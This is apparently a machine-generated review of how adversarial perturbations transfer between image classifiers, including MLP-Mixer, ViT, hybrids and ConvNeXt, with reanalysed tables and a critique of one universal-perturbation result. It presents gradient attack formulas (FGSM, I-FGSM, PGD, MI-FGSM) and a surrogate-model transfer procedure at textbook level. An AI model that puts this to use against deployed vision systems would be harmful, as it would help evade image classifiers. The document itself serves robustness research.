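# Adversarial transfer to and from MLP-Mixers, hybrid CNN-transformers and modern convolutional networks

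## The architectures, and how transfer between them is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Researchers usually train and compare these networks on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels, typically too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier pick the wrong class. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute one. The perturbed picture often fools other networks too, including ones whose weights the attacker has never seen. This is called transfer, and it worries security researchers because an attacker can prepare a perturbation on a public model and use it against a private one. The source model, which many papers call the surrogate, is the network whose gradients the attacker uses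 to compute the perturbation. The target model is the network the attacker then tries it on.

For most of the 2010s, the source and target models would both have been convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Between 2020 and 2022, several other designs reached similar accuracy. The vision transformer replaced convolution with self-attention, MLP-Mixer used neither, hybrids combined the two, and ConvNeXt redesigned the convolutional network to resemble a transformer. Perturbations transfer less readily between a convolutional network and a vision transformer than between two convolutional networks. *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models* (Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) noted that earlier work had left the reason unclear. The newer designs help in investigating it because they mix traits of convolutional networks and vision transformers in different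 proportions.

### Computing a perturbation

For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and a network $f$, the loss $L(f(x), y)$ is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

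Attackers work under a limit, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$: no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$ in either direction. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of eight brightness levels, about 3% of the range, and 16/255 allows twice that. The simplest attack under such a budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

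The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near $x$. A small change $r$ then raises the loss by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. Since no entry of $r$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in magnitude, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, regardless of the gradient's size.

The linear picture holds only near the starting image, so Kurakin and colleagues, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM (also the "basic iterative method"):

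$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its original and to the valid range. With a budget of 16 levels, a pixel that started at 100 cannot pass 116, and one that started at 250 stops at 255. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one level per step and took the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$ steps, or ten steps for a budget of eight levels. They chose this number to let a pixel reach its limit while keeping computation manageable.

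Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced, uses the same update. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), PGD restarts from many points inside the budget around the image to explore more of the loss surface. In the library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), I-FGSM is PGD with a per-pixel limit and no random start. The two are nearly interchangeable for transfer studies, where the number of steps and the budget matter more than which method is used.

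A perturbation that reliably fools its source model may still transfer badly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a large set of attacks on one source, ResNet-50, using 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and, for the iterative attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. Single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images and I-FGSM on 99.6%. But on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, FGSM had the higher rate, 54.6% against 36.5% for I-FGSM, counting images that VGG-16 misclassifies even without a perturbation. The usual explanation for I-FGSM's weaker transfer is that repeated steps fit the perturbation to features specific to the source model.

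One remedy is momentum. The attack MI-FGSM adds to each new gradient a decayed sum of the earlier ones,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\rVert_1},$$

and then steps along the sign of $g_{t+1}$. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues this raised the rate on a vision transformer from 7.5% to 14.5%, and a later gradient-based attack, GRA, reached 46.3% with the same source and budget, clean errors included in all three figures. A transfer rate therefore describes an attack as much as a pair of models, and comparisons across papers that used different attacks are worth very little.

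Whatever the attack, a transfer test runs as follows:

1. Take a set of images with known labels.
2. Run the attack on the source model and save the perturbed images. As a check, confirm that they fool the source; at 16/255 an iterative attack on an undefended network should succeed almost every time.
3. If the target takes a different input size, resize the perturbed images. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, do this.
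4. Feed the perturbed images to the target, without using its gradients, and record the class it returns for each.
5. Report the share of images on which the target errs. This share is the transfer rate.

The transfer rate can depend on direction, since perturbations from network A may fool B more often than those from B fool A. Tables in this literature normally list sources in rows and targets in columns. Hwang and colleagues average the two directions to get a single similarity score for a pair.

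### One image through six networks

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. The first layers of each network below, called the stem, turn those numbers into a grid of positions, each with its own vector of features. Each vector is called a token, and its entries are called channels. The later layers combine the channels within each token and use a token-mixing operator to move information between positions. The network in *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) is built around the separation of these two jobs.

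The architectures also differ in normalization and in whether the grid shrinks. Normalization rescales features to keep training stable. BatchNorm does this with statistics from the whole batch of training images, and LayerNorm with those of a single example. An isotropic network keeps the same grid size from the stem to the end, while a hierarchical one shrinks it in stages.

| Network | Stem | Token-mixing operator | Normalization | Grid |
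|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7×7 convolution with stride 2, then max pooling | 3×3 convolution | BatchNorm | hierarchical, 56×56 down to 7×7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16×16 patches | self-attention | LayerNorm | isotropic, 14×14 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 16×16 patches | fully connected layers across tokens | LayerNorm | isotropic, 14×14 |
| ConvMixer-1536/20 | 7×7 patches | 9×9 depthwise convolution | BatchNorm | isotropic, 32×32 |
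| Visformer-S | 7×7 convolution with stride 2, then 4×4 embedding | 3×3 group convolution, later self-attention | BatchNorm | hierarchical, 28×28 down to 7×7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4×4 patches | 7×7 depthwise convolution | LayerNorm | hierarchical, 56×56 down to 7×7 |

ResNet-50 is the standard convolutional network of the 2010s. Its stem computes weighted sums over 7×7-pixel windows spaced two pixels apart, so neighbouring windows overlap heavily. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves a 56×56 grid. Sixteen blocks follow in four stages. Each block narrows the channels with a 1×1 convolution, mixes neighbouring positions with a 3×3 convolution and widens the channels again. The grid halves in width and height between stages, while the channels grow from 256 to 2,048. The network then averages the 49 positions of the final grid, and a linear layer turns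 the average into 1,000 class scores. Each 3×3 convolution carries information only one position further, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only in its later layers.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 non-overlapping squares, each 16 by 16 pixels, a step called patchification. A shared linear map turns the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers in each square into a token of 768 channels. The network adds a position embedding to each token, because self-attention alone ignores order, and appends an extra token from which it reads the class at the end. In self-attention, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The output at each position is a weighted sum of all the values, with weights that depend on how well that position's query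 matches the keys. The mixing weights therefore change from image to image, and any patch can affect any other from the first layer on.

Mixer-B/16 starts from the same 196 tokens of 768 channels. Tolstikhin and colleagues treat them as a table $X$ with $S = 196$ rows, one per patch, and $C = 768$ columns, one per channel. Each of the twelve layers applies two small multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), each made of two fully connected layers with a nonlinearity $\sigma$ between them. The token-mixing MLP works down the columns:

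$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)_{*,i}\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, C$$

The channel-mixing MLP then works along the rows:

$$Y_{j,*} = U_{j,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(U)_{j,*}\big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, S$$

In the token-mixing step, $W_1$ maps a channel's 196 values, one per patch, to 384 hidden values, and $W_2$ maps those back to 196. All 768 channels share these two matrices. The channel-mixing step has a hidden width of 3,072 and shares its own two matrices across all patches. These sizes give token mixing about 150,000 weights per layer and channel mixing about 4.7 million, so token mixing, the part that distinguishes Mixer from a transformer, holds a small fraction of the network's weights.

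Mixer's token-mixing weights are the same for every image, unlike those of self-attention, and vary with position, unlike those of an ordinary convolution. The model can therefore learn specifically how patch 3 influences patch 90, and it does not use position embeddings. Tolstikhin and colleagues point out that Mixer can also be seen as an extreme convolutional network, with a filter as large as the whole image and the same filter weights for every channel. ResMLP, another attention-free network, came out a few days later. According to the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021), ResMLP cuts the token-mixing MLP from two fully connected layers to one and replaces LayerNorm with a simple learned rescaling.

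Trockman and Kolter (2022), in *Patches Are All You Need?*, kept the patches and the isotropic layout and put convolution back. Their larger ConvMixer cuts the image into 7-by-7 patches, which gives a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024 tokens, of 1,536 channels each. Every one of its twenty layers first mixes positions and then channels:

$$z'_l = \mathrm{BN}\big(\sigma\{\mathrm{Depthwise}(z_{l-1})\}\big) + z_{l-1}, \qquad z_l = \mathrm{BN}\big(\sigma\{\mathrm{Pointwise}(z'_l)\}\big)$$

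A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, here with a 9×9 window, so it moves information only between positions. A pointwise convolution has a 1×1 window and mixes the channels at each position. BN is BatchNorm. Patch size matters more than filter size for accuracy in this design. The network lost about one percentage point when Trockman and Kolter shrank the filter from 9×9 to 3×3, and about 2.5 points when they doubled the patch size to 14.

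To design the hybrid Visformer, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) turned a small vision transformer into ResNet-50 in eight steps, measured accuracy after each, and combined the steps that helped. Visformer-S starts with a 7×7 convolution of stride 2, as ResNet-50 does, then embeds 4×4 blocks of the resulting feature map, which brings the grid to 28×28. The first stage has seven convolutional blocks. The later stages, at 14×14 and 7×7, use self-attention, because Chen and colleagues found that attention added almost nothing to accuracy on the finer grid. The network therefore processes a perturbation with overlapping filters before it applies attention. Under a strict definition, Visformer does not patchify the image, because it divides features rather than pixels into non-overlapping blocks. Other hybrids may have a different stem or use attention in different places.

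ConvNeXt is a convolutional network without attention. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) developed it in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* by changing a ResNet step by step toward Swin, a hierarchical transformer that restricts attention to local windows. ConvNeXt-T cuts the image into 4×4 patches, which gives 56 × 56 = 3,136 tokens of 96 channels. Each block applies a 7×7 depthwise convolution, LayerNorm, and two pointwise layers that expand the channels fourfold and shrink them again, with a single activation function between them. The blocks are grouped into stages of 3, 3, 9 and 3, and separate 2×2 convolutions halve the grid's height and width between stages. ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters, close to the 28.3 million in Swin-T, the smallest Swin.

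### Three candidate predictors, and why they come bundled

How well a perturbation transfers between two of these networks may depend on their token-mixing operators. If attention and convolution combine information across an image differently, a perturbation tuned to one may miss what the other responds to. On this view, perturbations should transfer easily between ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, and less easily between MLP-Mixer and either convolutional networks or transformers.

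Patchification is the second candidate. The gradient reaches the pixels through the stem, so a stem of non-overlapping patches may leave its grid in the perturbation. If it does, ConvNeXt, ConvMixer, Mixer and ViT would resemble one another more than any of them resembles ResNet-50, though their differing patch sizes (4, 7 and 16 pixels) complicate the prediction.

The last candidate is the training recipe, which covers data, augmentation, optimizer, schedule and everything else outside the architecture. Mixup and CutMix blend two training images and their labels, and label smoothing discourages full confidence in any class. Both practices plausibly reshape the loss surface that an attack climbs. Recipes changed at the same time as architectures, so a network's date is a fair guide to how it was trained.

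ConvNeXt adopted the transformer's stem, normalization and training recipe together, and kept only convolution from earlier convolutional networks. If perturbations crafted on Swin fool ConvNeXt more often than they fool ResNet-50, any of these three changes could be the reason.

Liu and colleagues did separate the effects of the training recipe and the architecture on accuracy, averaging three training runs at each step. Before changing the architecture, they retrained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to Swin's: 300 passes through the data instead of 90, the AdamW optimizer, Mixup, CutMix, two other augmentations, label smoothing and stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training. This raised accuracy by 2.7 points, from 76.1% to 78.8%, which is nearly half of the 5.8-point gain from the original ResNet-50 to the finished ConvNeXt-T. In a larger version that started from ResNet-200,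 the recipe accounted for 2.9 of the 5.4 points gained.

The patchify stem, by contrast, moved accuracy from 79.4% to 79.5%, less than the spread between random seeds, and the switch from BatchNorm to LayerNorm added under a tenth of a point. The stem could still matter for transfer, which Liu and colleagues did not measure, because two networks with the same accuracy can fail on quite different perturbations. Their experiment shows that the usual comparison, an old ResNet-50 against a new transformer, mixes a large training effect with any effect of the architecture.

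Training every network under one recipe looks like the obvious fix, but recipes and architectures interact. Chen and colleagues trained each of their networks twice, once under a short, traditional recipe of 90 epochs (passes through the data) with light augmentation, and once under a long modern one of 300 epochs with heavy augmentation:

| Network | Traditional recipe | Modern recipe |
|---|---|---|
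| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| DeiT-S (small vision transformer) | 63.1% | 80.1% |
| Visformer-S (hybrid) | 77.2% | 82.2% |

The transformer loses 17 points under the traditional recipe, while ResNet-50 barely changes, so a study that used this recipe for all three models would compare two good classifiers with a poor one. Some combinations are also hard to train. When Chen and colleagues put BatchNorm into an intermediate network that still used self-attention throughout, training had trouble converging. This may partly explain why attention and LayerNorm so often appear together, and it leaves gaps in any attempt to try every combination.

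Public checkpoints also differ in their training data, which makes architectures harder to compare. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) compared a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a set of about 14 million images, with Mixers and ResNets trained only on the standard 1.3 million. They also tested ResNets pre-trained on hashtagged pictures and ViTs trained without the extra data, and they conceded that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

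Some pairs come closer to a fair test of the mixing operator. ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 share a stem, a normalization, a width and an isotropic layout, so the operator is the main architectural difference between them. ConvMixer uses patches without attention. Trockman and Kolter built it because they suspected that papers on new mixing operations had credited those operations with gains that came from patch embeddings and the isotropic layout. Liu and colleagues also built isotropic ConvNeXts with the same widths as ViTs and a 14-by-14 grid throughout, and the two families were within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy at all three sizes. These pairs allow the operator to be tested at nearly equal accuracy, though most transfer studies use ConvNeXt's normal hierarchical form.

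### Two ways to score a transfer test

Papers disagree on which images to count. Under one rule the transfer rate is the share of all perturbed images that the target gets wrong. Wang and colleagues define it so, and Benz and colleagues describe their success rate as the share of samples that the model classifies differently from the true class, which appears to include clean errors as well. Under the other rule the rate covers only images that the models classified correctly before the attack. Iijima and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both require a correct answer from source and target alike:

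$$R_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{|X_{ST}|}\sum_{x \in X_{ST}} \mathbb{1}\big(T(x^{adv}_S) \neq y\big)$$

$X_{ST}$ is the set of images that both source $S$ and target $T$ classify correctly, and $x^{adv}_S$ is the image with a perturbation generated using $S$.

Counting every error favours accurate targets. Suppose a target has clean accuracy $a$ and the perturbation flips a share $q$ of the images it had right. If the images it had wrong stay wrong, the all-errors rate is

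$$R_{\text{all}} = (1 - a) + a\,q$$

The term $1 - a$ has nothing to do with the attack. Benz and colleagues list clean accuracies on their test images, an ImageNet-style set from a 2017 competition, and those figures show what the rule does to targets that are equally easy to fool:

| Target | Clean accuracy | $R_{\text{all}}$ if the attack flips nothing | $R_{\text{all}}$ if it flips 10% of correct images |
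|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.7% | 9.3% | 18.4% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 22.4% |
| Mixer-L/16 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 28.0% |

The four targets in the last column are equally vulnerable by construction, yet Mixer-L/16 appears nearly twelve points worse than ResNet-50. This distortion is largest when transfer is low, as it is between architecture families. Benz and colleagues reported a rate of 13.6% when they attacked ViT-L/16 with perturbations from ResNet-50, but ViT-L/16 misclassifies 10.7% of those images without any perturbation. If it still misclassified those images under attack, the attack caused errors on only about 3% of the images it had classified correctly.

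The baseline error rate also depends on which images a study uses. Mixer-B/16 has an accuracy of 86.2% on the competition images and 76.5% on the ordinary ImageNet validation set, so its error rate before any attack would be 13.8% on the first set and 23.5% on the second.

Restricting the count to correct images removes the baseline but has a cost of its own. The set $X_{ST}$ changes with every pair of models, so two entries in the same table may rest on different pictures, and a weak model contributes only the easier ones. A less accurate network may also hold its correct answers by thinner margins, in which case part of the accuracy effect survives the correction. Hwang and colleagues dealt with this by admitting only networks with an accuracy between 79% and 83%. The set-ups of the four transfer studies differ in other ways as well:

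| Study | Attack | Budget | Images | Counts clean errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and colleagues | I-FGSM, 7 steps | 16/255 | 2017 competition set | apparently yes |
| Iijima and colleagues | AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks | 8/255 | CIFAR-10, enlarged to 224×224 | no |
| Hwang and colleagues | PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 5,000 ImageNet validation images | no |
| Wang and colleagues | many, mostly 10 steps | 16/255 | 1,000 ImageNet-style images | yes |

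## Measured transfer to and from MLP-Mixer

The first broad transfer table to include MLP-Mixer came out in 2021, the same year as the network. Benz and colleagues used eight public models. Four were the base and large sizes of ViT and Mixer, all with 16-pixel patches. The other four were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each in an ordinary version and in one pre-trained on hashtagged photographs. They attacked each model with seven steps of I-FGSM at a budget of 16/255 and tested the perturbed images on the other seven. The test set was small, with 1,000 images from 430 classes, according to an earlier workshop paper on the same experiments by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*.

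The table below gives the main part of Benz and colleagues' results, with source models in rows. Each entry is the percentage of images that the target model misclassified. The last row gives the error rate on unperturbed images, calculated from the clean accuracies they list.

| Source | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 | Mixer-L/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 100 | 48.8 | 50.5 | 31.7 |
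| Mixer-B/16 | 33.9 | 100 | 89.1 | 32.0 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 27.7 | 80.3 | 99.7 | 28.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7 | 28.4 | 34.5 | 100 |
| No attack | 9.3 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 7.0 |

Every attack succeeded on its own source model, so low rates elsewhere in the table reflect poor transfer rather than a failed attack. Perturbations transfer easily between the two Mixers and much less easily between architecture families. Benz and colleagues concluded that models with similar structures learn similar features, and that convolutional networks are more easily fooled by perturbations from a different architecture. The raw figures for Mixer-B hardly fit the second conclusion, since perturbations transfer between it and ResNet-50 at nearly the same rate in each direction (32.0% and 28.4%).

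### Taking out the clean errors

That near-tie comes mostly from how errors are counted. The rates in the table appear to include clean errors, and none is lower than its target's clean error rate.

Mixer-B misclassifies 138 of the 1,000 clean images and 284 of the same images with perturbations generated on ResNet-50. If the original 138 stay wrong, the perturbations caused 146 errors among the 862 images that Mixer-B had classified correctly, or 16.9%. In the other direction, ResNet-50 misclassifies 70 clean images and 320 images with perturbations generated on Mixer-B. Under the same assumption, the perturbations caused 250 errors among the 930 images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, or 26.9%.

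In general this means solving the earlier formula for the share $q$ of correct images that the attack flips:

$$q = \frac{R_{\text{all}} - (1 - a)}{a}$$

where $a$ is the target's clean accuracy. Applied to the whole table, it gives:

| Source | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 | Mixer-L/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | | 40.6 | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 27.1 | | 86.4 | 26.9 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 20.3 | 77.1 | | 23.0 |
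| ResNet-50 | 9.3 | 16.9 | 18.1 | |

The correction widens the gap between Mixer-B and ResNet-50 from under four points to ten. Mixer-B's perturbations therefore fool ResNet-50 more often than ResNet-50's fool Mixer-B, and the remark about convolutional targets holds for Mixer too. Mixer-L no longer looks easier to fool than Mixer-B. ResNet-50's perturbations seemed to fool Mixer-L six points more often, but the corrected difference is about one point, which is within sampling error for 1,000 images. The ViT–Mixer asymmetry shrinks only slightly, from 14.9 points to 13.5.

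These corrected figures are approximate because a perturbation might by luck make the target classify correctly an image it had wrong before. If that happened to a tenth of Mixer-B's 138 clean errors, ResNet-50's corrected rate against it would be 18.6% instead of 16.9%. Shifts of this size would not reorder the main comparisons. The correction also leaves in images that the source misclassified before the attack. Hwang and colleagues and Iijima and colleagues exclude those images, so the corrected figures are still not directly comparable with theirs.

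### Mixer as a source

Two sources can be compared against the same target without correcting for its clean errors, which are the same in both cases. Mixer-B and ViT-B transfer almost equally well to ResNets. ViT-B's perturbations fool ResNet-50 on 31.7% of images and Mixer-B's on 32.0%, while for ResNet-18 the rates are 40.9% and 40.8%. The workshop paper by Benz and colleagues adds two more pre-trained ResNets, and across all six ResNet targets the two sources differ by at most 1.4 percentage points.

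ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 differ mainly in how they mix tokens. If the source's token-mixing operator governed transfer to convolutional networks, we would expect at least some difference between the two here. A difference in training could have cancelled the effect of the architecture, but it would have had to do so on six targets.

The source matters a great deal when the target is a ViT. After correction, ViT-L's perturbations flip 90% of the images that ViT-B had right, Mixer-B's flip 27% and ResNet-50's flip 9%. A source that shares ViT-B's patch stem therefore does about three times as well as a ResNet, and still falls far short of another ViT. Averaging the two directions, as Hwang and colleagues do, gives a rough order of similarity:

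| Pair | Corrected transfer rate, mean of both directions |
|---|---|
| Mixer-B and Mixer-L | 82% |
| ViT-B and Mixer-B | 34% |
| Mixer-B and ResNet-50 | 22% |
| ViT-B and ResNet-50 | 18% |

Sharing 16-pixel patches is clearly not enough to make two networks fail on the same adversarial examples. The difference between ViT-B and Mixer-B could come from attention or from training, since the ViTs in the transfer table had extra pre-training on ImageNet-21K and the Mixers did not. The two Mixers share both operator and training data, so the 82% transfer between them cannot be credited to the operator alone.

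Benz and colleagues also had ViTs trained without the extra data, but they attacked these only directly and left them out of the transfer test. The direct attacks suggest that this omission matters. PGD with a tiny budget of 0.3/255 fooled the pre-trained ViT-B on 63.6% of images, Mixer-B on 63.4%, and the ViT-B without extra data on 68.3%, so the ViT's training made more difference than the choice between the pre-trained ViT and Mixer. Transfer rates might not shift in the same way, but better training of one model might explain why ViT-B fools Mixer-B more often than the reverse.

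Unexpectedly, the larger Mixer-L is a weaker source than Mixer-B against every ViT and ResNet that Benz and colleagues tried. It is also less accurate, at 71.8% on the ImageNet validation set against 76.5%, presumably because the larger network overfits when it trains on ImageNet alone. Transfer results from one Mixer checkpoint may therefore not hold for another, such as one trained on more data.

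Little evidence on Mixer as a source has appeared since. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer*, raised its transfer rates by modifying the source model to mask parts of each layer's input. Recent papers tend to use MLP models as targets or to skip them. *Season* (2026), which proposes a way to refine gradients during an attack, uses ResNet-50 as its source and Mixer-B/16 as one of eight targets. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes the hybrid Visformer among its undefended targets but no MLP model. The 2021 table, made with a weak attack on 1,000 images, therefore remains the main measurement of how well plain Mixer gradients transfer to other architectures. On that evidence, Mixer-B is about as good a source as ViT-B against ResNets and a better source than a ResNet against ViTs.

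### Mixer as a target

In the corrected table, Mixer-B falls between ResNets and ViTs as a target, with perturbations from either family transferring better to it than to the other family. ResNet-50's perturbations flip 17% of Mixer-B's correct answers but only 9% of ViT-B's. ViT-L's perturbations flip 37% of Mixer-B's correct answers and 26% of ResNet-50's.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found a similar ordering with direct attacks in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They used PGD with a budget of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness level. Accuracy fell to 48.9% for ViT-B/16, 41.9% for Mixer-B/16 and 28.2% for a ResNet-50. These accuracies measure how hard each model is to fool with its own gradients, not how well attacks transfer between models. For transfer, they used single-step FGSM and published a heat map without numbers. Like Benz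 and colleagues, they found that perturbations transfer more readily from ViTs to convolutional networks than the other way.

Stronger attacks produce much higher transfer rates. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran seven modern attacks for ten steps each, using the same 2017 competition images and 16/255 budget as the earlier study. Most of these attacks average gradients over random points near the current image to avoid sharp peaks in the source's loss, on the theory that a perturbation in a broad, flat region is less specific to that model. With ViT-B/16 as the source, the weakest of the seven fooled MLP-Mixer on 89.1% of images, compared with 48.8% for the same pair of architectures in Benz and colleagues' study.

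The study also used Swin-T, the small hierarchical transformer, as a source. These are the lowest and highest rates among the seven attacks:

| Target | Source ViT-B/16 | Source Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | 89.1–96.7% | 67.2–93.2% |
| ResMLP | 96.3–99.5% | 69.3–97.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 86.0–91.7% | 80.7–94.7% |
| VGG-19 | 77.9–89.8% | 72.3–94.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.6–88.2% | 60.7–91.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 66.6–84.1% | 49.5–87.1% |

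The rates count all perturbed images, including any the target already misclassified, and Zhang and colleagues give no clean error for the MLP targets. This makes little difference at such a high rate. If their MLP-Mixer had the 13.8% clean error of the Mixer-B in the older study, the 89.1% would become 87.4% among images it classified correctly before the attack. Clean errors matter more in comparisons between targets, because MobileNet-v2 and VGG-19 are old networks with their own clean errors.

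With ViT-B/16 as the source, the two MLP models are the easiest targets in the study, with higher success rates than every convolutional network under all seven attacks. With Swin-T as the source, MLP-Mixer is a harder target than MobileNet-v2 and VGG-19 under every attack. The success rate against MLP-Mixer also varies much more between attacks with Swin-T, by 26 percentage points compared with fewer than eight for ViT-B/16. Convolutional sources do much worse against MLP-Mixer, with success rates of 41.7% to 62.3% for ResNet-50.

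Both ViT-B/16 and Swin-T use self-attention, so attention in the source model does not explain the difference between them. ViT-B/16 has the same 16-pixel patches and single resolution as Mixer-B/16, while Swin-T starts from 4-pixel patches and shrinks its grid. The pattern fits the idea that shared patches, or a shared layout, help perturbations transfer. It is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues do not say which size of MLP-Mixer they used, and the two transformers probably differ in training as well. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that convolutional networks and transformers extract information differently, does not account for a gap between two transformers.

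### The universal-perturbation result

A universal perturbation is a single pattern meant to fool a model on most images when added unchanged to each one. It is harder to compute than a separate perturbation for each image, and it usually transfers less well. Benz and colleagues computed one on each of their eight models, with a smaller budget of 10/255, and tested it on the other seven. The entries again include images that the models misclassified without any perturbation.

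| Source | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 | Mixer-L/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 37.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 42.1 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 31.7 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 16.6 | 98.6 | 96.7 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 13.5 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 91.9 |

Both Mixers misclassify 95% to 97% of images under a universal perturbation computed on any of the other models. The same perturbations have little effect on the ViTs unless they were computed on another ViT. For example, the one from ResNet-50 raises ViT-B's error only from 9.3% to 12.2%. Mixer is unremarkable as a source of universal perturbations, and those computed on it fool ResNet-50 slightly less often than those from ViT-B.

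Benz and colleagues concluded that Mixer is extremely vulnerable to universal attacks, and wrote that "we have no clear explanation for the observed phenomenon". They attributed a tile pattern in the perturbations from ViTs and Mixers to the division of the image into patches, and noted that Mixer's patterns were less smooth than the others. Neither observation explains the results in the Mixer columns, where perturbations from ResNets work just as well.

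The fooling rate on Mixer-B hardly depends on the source model. Transfer normally reflects a weakness that two models share, so it should increase with their similarity, as it does for the other targets. Universal perturbations from the seven other models fool ResNet-50 on 26.0% to 63.3% of images and ViT-B on 11.8% to 42.1%. For Mixer-B the range is 95.3% to 96.3%, a spread that chance alone could produce on 1,000 images, so these rates carry no information about similarity between models. Either almost any fixed pattern of this strength fools Mixer, or something went wrong in the test when Mixer was the target.

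Mixer may have a real weakness to universal perturbations, because it applies the same token-mixing weights to the pattern in every image, while a transformer's attention weights change with the image. This could plausibly make Mixer easy to fool with a universal perturbation tuned to its own weights. It is less clear why a pattern computed on ResNet-18, without using Mixer's weights, should work almost as well.

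Other results in the same study also suggest that Mixer is not fragile in general. I-FGSM perturbations from ResNet-18, computed separately for each image and with a 60% larger budget, fool Mixer-B on only 28.9% of images. On ImageNet-C, a version of the validation set with noise, blur, snow and other corruptions, Mixer-B reaches 47.0% accuracy and ResNet-50 reaches 39.2%, although the two are nearly equal on clean images.

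One possible fault in the universal test is incorrect input normalization. Networks expect pixel values shifted and scaled with the constants used in training, and these differ among public models. If the test used the wrong constants for Mixer, or scaled the perturbation wrongly before adding it, Mixer could fail regardless of which model the perturbation came from. The paper does not describe the normalization. However, Mixer's clean accuracy and I-FGSM results look normal, so such an error would have to be limited to the code for the universal test and not affect the ViTs.

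Three checks would go a long way towards settling the matter:

- Run the universal test with a perturbation of zero. Mixer-B should return its clean error of 13.8%, and a much higher figure would expose a fault.
- Add random noise of 10/255 in place of the perturbation. An error near 95% would mean that Mixer is sensitive to almost any pattern at this strength, and the result would say nothing about transfer.
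- Raise the budget gradually from zero and see whether the error climbs smoothly and at the same pace for every source.

Benz and colleagues report none of these, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Until someone does, the universal result is a poor basis for ranking Mixer against other targets. The image-specific tests are a better basis, and in them attacks transfer to Mixer fairly easily from ViTs and less easily from ResNets.

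## Measured transfer for hybrid models and ConvNeXt

If transfer depends mainly on the token-mixing operator, perturbations from a ResNet should fool a hybrid of convolution and self-attention more often than they fool a ViT, and perturbations from a ViT should fool the hybrid less often than they fool another transformer. ConvNeXt tests this differently, because it keeps convolution but takes its stem, normalization and training recipe from transformers. If those parts matter more than the operator, perturbations from a ResNet should fool ConvNeXt about as rarely as they fool Swin.

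### Visformer beside three transformers

The hybrid Visformer and the transformers ViT, Swin and PiT are the four targets that use attention in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. PiT uses pooling to shrink its token grid in deeper layers. The perturbation budget is 16/255, and the success rates count images that the target misclassifies even without an attack.

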